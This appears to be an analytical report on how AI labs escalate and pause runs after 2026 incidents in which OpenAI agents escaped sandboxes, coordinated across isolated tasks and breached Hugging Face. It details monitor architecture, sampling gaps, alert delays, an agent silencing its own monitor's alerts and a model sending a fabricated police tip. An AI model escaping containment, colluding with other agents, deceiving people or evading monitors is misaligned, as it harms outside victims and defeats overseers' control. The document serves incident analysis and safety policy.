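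The August report changed the criticism by showing that people had noticed some of the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says "the interesting part is the calendar". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* finds it understandable that staff might miss models exchanging messages or reaching the internet, but says that noticing and failing to act "boggles my mind". That criticism is strongest for the May observation, because staff did investigate the June alert, then made a judgement that turned out badly.

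A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised its terms and called for outside investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". On Line 6B, such access let investigators ask staff what they had known at each handover. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the conversations were about the agents and the data. METR itself has proposed a broader investigation, covered in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess the developer's remedies. This could take weeks or months.

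### Whether staff should have stopped the evaluation on 27 June

The June alert may have seemed less alarming to the people on call than it does in hindsight. A port sweep is unremarkable in a test of hacking ability, and staff could hardly complete such a test if they stopped every run that scanned a network. They also had few public precedents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the on-call staff broke a rule or knew about the internet access seen in May.

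Besides the port sweep, the responders had found that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages and using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. The evaluation could explain why an agent scanned for weaknesses, but not why it was working with agents in other sandboxes. The staff had already seen isolation fail, but they did not know how far the agents could get.

That uncertainty favoured a pause. Under the stopping calculation used for pipelines, a stop that causes little loss is justified even when serious harm is fairly unlikely. Pausing an evaluation interrupts no deliveries and leaves no customers without a service, though it does use up computing time and some interrupted runs may have to start again. OpenAI has not published the size of these losses, but it accepted a pause of about two days in July once the store had failed.

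A pause in June would not necessarily have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July, after OpenAI had already paused once, repaired the store and restarted. If staff had stopped on 27 June, fixed the flaw they could see and resumed, new agents might have found another way out just as quickly. The pause needed to last until somebody had explained how the agents were communicating and shown that they no longer could. Disconnecting the evaluation from the shared store, as OpenAI did on 20 July, would have been safer still.

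The on-call staff could not have been expected to foresee an attack on another company, but a pause was reasonable to expect, or at least a call to the people responsible for the model's training, who might have connected the message board with what the internal team saw in May. OpenAI bears more responsibility for the missing call than whoever was on duty, because the company has described no trigger that required it. OpenAI says only that the staff "advised" against the need to stop, so it is unclear who had the authority to decide. The staff would deserve less criticism if harmless evaluations had regularly produced message boards as well as port sweeps, but OpenAI has not published how often either occurred.

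## Alert and escalation rules for AI training and deployment

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, no rule required its on-call staff to stop the evaluation on 27 June 2026. The company published such a rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, which sets out the main steps. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach added details eight days later.

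### OpenAI's path from alert to pause

1. Automated monitors review an agent's actions and written reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
2. When the monitors find something concerning, the system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to issue the notification within 30 minutes.
3. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
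4. The people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. If nobody answers within a short period, software terminates the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this last step in August.

If both half-hours run to the end, an agent can continue for an hour after the monitors first find a problem. At one action every five seconds, that is 720 actions. The July attack on Hugging Face took many hours to spread between servers, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. That would be too slow for an agent that could do damage in minutes, for example by publishing stolen passwords.

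On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under the rule, they would have had to clear the alert or pause the runs about five hours sooner if the alert had been in the most severe class.

It is harder to tell whether the August rule would have changed the June decision. Responders established that the alert was genuine, but advised that the evaluation need not stop. Under the August rule, they could not have cleared a genuine alert of the highest severity as a false positive. But a port sweep during a hacking test might have received a lower rating, and the rule would not have applied. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board that responders found in June.

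The rule's wording also avoids the confusion over the word "false" on Line 6B, where an analyst dismissed a leak alarm because the software was unreliable. At OpenAI, doubts about a monitor do not justify continuing, because they do not show that its alert was wrong.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that responders are "required" to pause, but OpenAI says they are "expected" to. Alerts also go to three teams, and the rule doesn't name who decides, so each team may wait for the others. OpenAI plans to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Until it does, an engineer who pauses an expensive training run overnight can't be sure that managers will support the decision.

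### The monitoring system in late 2026

On 29 October, OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system starts with checks that take little compute and moves to ones that take more. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks suspicious, an investigating agent can read the whole history and run code in a sandbox. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

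The classifiers may miss a new kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not flag. If the classifiers miss a behaviour completely, the sample has a 51% chance of including at least one of 14 separate instances, and a 95% chance with 59 instances. Sampling is a reasonable way to find a repeated behaviour, such as leaving notes for other agents, but poor protection against a single disastrous act.

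By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.) The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

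These alerts are still needed despite better containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) reports that agents the company used to attack its own defences found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) still lists monitoring as one of several layers of protection, along with sandboxes, alignment training and safeguards that block actions.

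### How well the monitors have performed

The published results all come from OpenAI. The earliest concern a monitor that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check internal coding agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor analysed tens of millions of agent sessions in the five months to March 2026. None caused an alert of the highest severity. About 1,000 caused moderate alerts that people had to review, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, or one in 20,000 sessions if there were 20 million in total.

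LLMBase reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes after they ended, which is too late to interrupt them. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, but employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that it catches well-hidden misbehaviour. AI News notes that many of the behaviours OpenAI is looking for appear only in long sessions with real tools, where employees are less likely to read every step.

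The lack of top-severity alerts could mean that nothing serious happened, or that the monitor missed something serious. To tell which, the company would have to plant realistic violations in ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor caught.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach with its new monitors running. According to Business Today, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

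Those figures seem to leave out the agents' first contact with the internet, early on 8 July. The first theft from Hugging Face came early on 11 July. If "more than 30 hours" means only slightly more, the alert would have come late on 9 July, nearly two days after that first contact. OpenAI may be counting the escape from when an agent later took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. An alert at that point would still have left enough time to stop the attack.

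A replay is also an easier test than a live incident. The engineers already knew what the agents had done when they improved the monitors, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. Nor does a replay test how people respond to an alert. In June, OpenAI received a genuine alert two weeks before the theft, but the evaluation continued.

### A fast alert and a slow stop in September

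In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a fault it found in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today reports that a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident is better evidence than the replay because the staff did not know in advance what the model would do.

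According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an automatic shutdown failed to end the run, and the model ran for another two and a half hours after the alert. Reaching the internet from a sealed environment looks like a violation of a critical security boundary. If OpenAI classed it that way, staff should have cleared the alert or paused the run within 30 minutes, and the run lasted about two hours too long. They may have kept it going to study the model, since Business Today presents the early alert as a chance to investigate while training continued, but the August rule includes no exception for observation.

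Forkast's account also suggests that OpenAI had some form of automatic shutdown by September, though it may have been separate from the one planned for unanswered pages. It is unclear whether a working automatic shutdown now covers every run. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the incident and resumed on 1 October. Two days later, an agent switched off the alerts from its own monitor.

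### Anthropic and other laboratories

Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026 that it too had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

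A company needs both a broad pause like Anthropic's, which covered whole categories of work, and a rule for individual alerts like OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The pause gives engineers time to correct a fault that affects many runs, but an on-call responder still needs a rule for handling the next alert after work resumes.

A 30-minute limit that starts with an alert does not cover the time before anyone receives one, and some failures at other laboratories occurred in that period. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a fabricated tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

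The same article, by a co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of them reached an outside party. It estimates that the true total is probably above 80, but that figure is a personal tally.

### The US government's ten practices

On 16 October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is what US officials now call advanced AI.

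Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no one outside the company is affected. A near-miss is not an incident but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By the first definition, OpenAI very probably had a control incident on 26 June, when agents took administrator control of the package store, about two weeks before the theft from Hugging Face.

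The ten practices fall into five stages. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them all.

| Stage | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach and how they communicate; define severity levels; run drills; give outsiders a way to report incidents |
| Detect | Define each agent's boundaries; watch the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network; keep agents away from the monitors |
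| Respond | Preserve logs and copies of the model; shut down the affected agents automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies; check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work; confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Notify affected parties and the government; share information publicly where appropriate |

The response stage goes further than OpenAI's August rule because software stops the affected agents before anyone has diagnosed the problem. A company should also have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under such a policy, a silent monitor is a reason to stop. This would have been appropriate in OpenAI's case of 3 October, when the monitor kept working but its alerts no longer reached anyone.

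Senior leaders should approve the start or restart of a run only if they are satisfied with the risk. This would help only if they had the right information. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, so they could have approved the restart in good faith.

OpenAI went through something like the recovery stage with an earlier model trained for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended internal access after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed. It then built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access.

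The agencies tell companies to score the severity of incidents but defer a common scoring method to future work. Their definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused by hiding commands in text the agent read, because they treat those actions as instructed. TechRadar criticises this exclusion because the victim suffers the same harm. The exclusion also makes the definition a poor escalation trigger, since a responder may not know in the first half-hour whether an attacker was involved. A company should therefore stop the agent before classifying the incident.

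NIST is also revising its general guidance on incident response, after a May 2026 workshop that drew more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants warned agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The National Law Review expects the ten practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

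### Telling people outside the company

When an AI agent enters someone else's system, the company that runs the agent may know before the system's owner does. The owner can't change passwords or check for damage until somebody tells them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from the May workshop, distinguishes formal incident reports to a government body from the ongoing sharing of safety information. A warning to the system's owner is a third kind of message and is usually the most urgent.

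On 18 June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Depending on the day in August, discovery took 44 to 74 days and reporting took another 10 to 40. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the second was a failure of escalation because somebody at OpenAI already knew about the access.

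Several laws now set deadlines for reports to regulators:

| Rule | First report due | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
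| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate public authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The state |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. All these reporting periods begin when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so none would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare access. None of the rules requires a report to the Australian government.

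The laws also cover fewer incidents than the agencies' definition. In California, loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody could therefore fall outside the law. The EU Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which may exempt an unreleased model like the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

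These thresholds make sense for reports to a regulator, which would struggle to examine every near-miss. They would be far too high for escalation inside a company, where the aim is to act before anyone is hurt. A company that based its escalation rules on the legal definitions would have had little reason to escalate the messages in May or the port sweep in June.

California's law may help internal escalation more by protecting employees. Large developers must give staff who manage the most serious risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and must update them monthly on what the company has done. The Sarnia operator on Line 6B had no such route when three colleagues disagreed with him. However, monthly updates are far too slow when a run has to be stopped the same night.

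### Comparison with plant practice

The alert load in OpenAI's March figures was very low, at seven alerts a day, which is about as many as a plant operator can comfortably handle in an hour. But a responder may need the full half-hour to investigate an AI agent, compared with perhaps three minutes for a plant alarm, and monitoring has expanded greatly since March.

Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and ten of them involve a serious violation. Its monitors catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one harmless task in 10,000. Responders receive about 109 pages a day, and only about 8% are real. At 20 minutes a page, they need more than 36 hours of work every day, so at least two people must always be on duty. If one false alarm in ten takes longer to clear than the time limit allows, they have to pause harmless work about ten times a day.

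Responders under that pressure would soon find reasons to clear pages quickly, as pipeline operators did when most of their leak alarms proved harmless. If only one harmless task in 100,000 triggered a page, the load would fall to 19 pages a day, nearly half of them real. When violations are rare, how well the 30-minute rule works depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI has not published for its top-severity pages.

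A run can also continue well past the time limit if the half-hour restarts each time the responder changes. If a page arrives at 8:50 and the on-call rota changes at 9:00, the incoming responder should keep the original 9:20 deadline and receive a written note of what the outgoing responder has checked. Neither of OpenAI's August documents mentions a written handover between responders. The June and July investigations suggest that OpenAI needs one, along with a shared record where responders can find earlier alerts about the same system.

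OpenAI's rule lets paged responders end an experiment, which compares well with plant practice. Enbridge's operators had similar authority on paper, but it did little good when a more experienced colleague disagreed. OpenAI could make the authority more credible by naming one person on each shift who can order a pause and promising not to penalise needless pauses.

Drills would test the whole path from alert to shutdown, and they are the only practice responders get when a monitor produces no top-severity alerts in five months. One useful drill would place a realistic violation in a low-value run at night and measure the time until every affected process has stopped. In another, responders would leave the page unanswered to test the automatic shutdown. Staff should label each drill clearly in the system and prepare a way to cancel it, given Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

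No major laboratory appears to publish how many pages each responder receives, what share are false alarms, or how often a time limit has led to a pause. Drill results and on-call handover procedures are equally hard to find. Outsiders can estimate the delay between an alert and a stop in only two of OpenAI's cases. It was about five and a half hours on 19 July, before the new rule, and two and a half hours in September, if Forkast's account is right.
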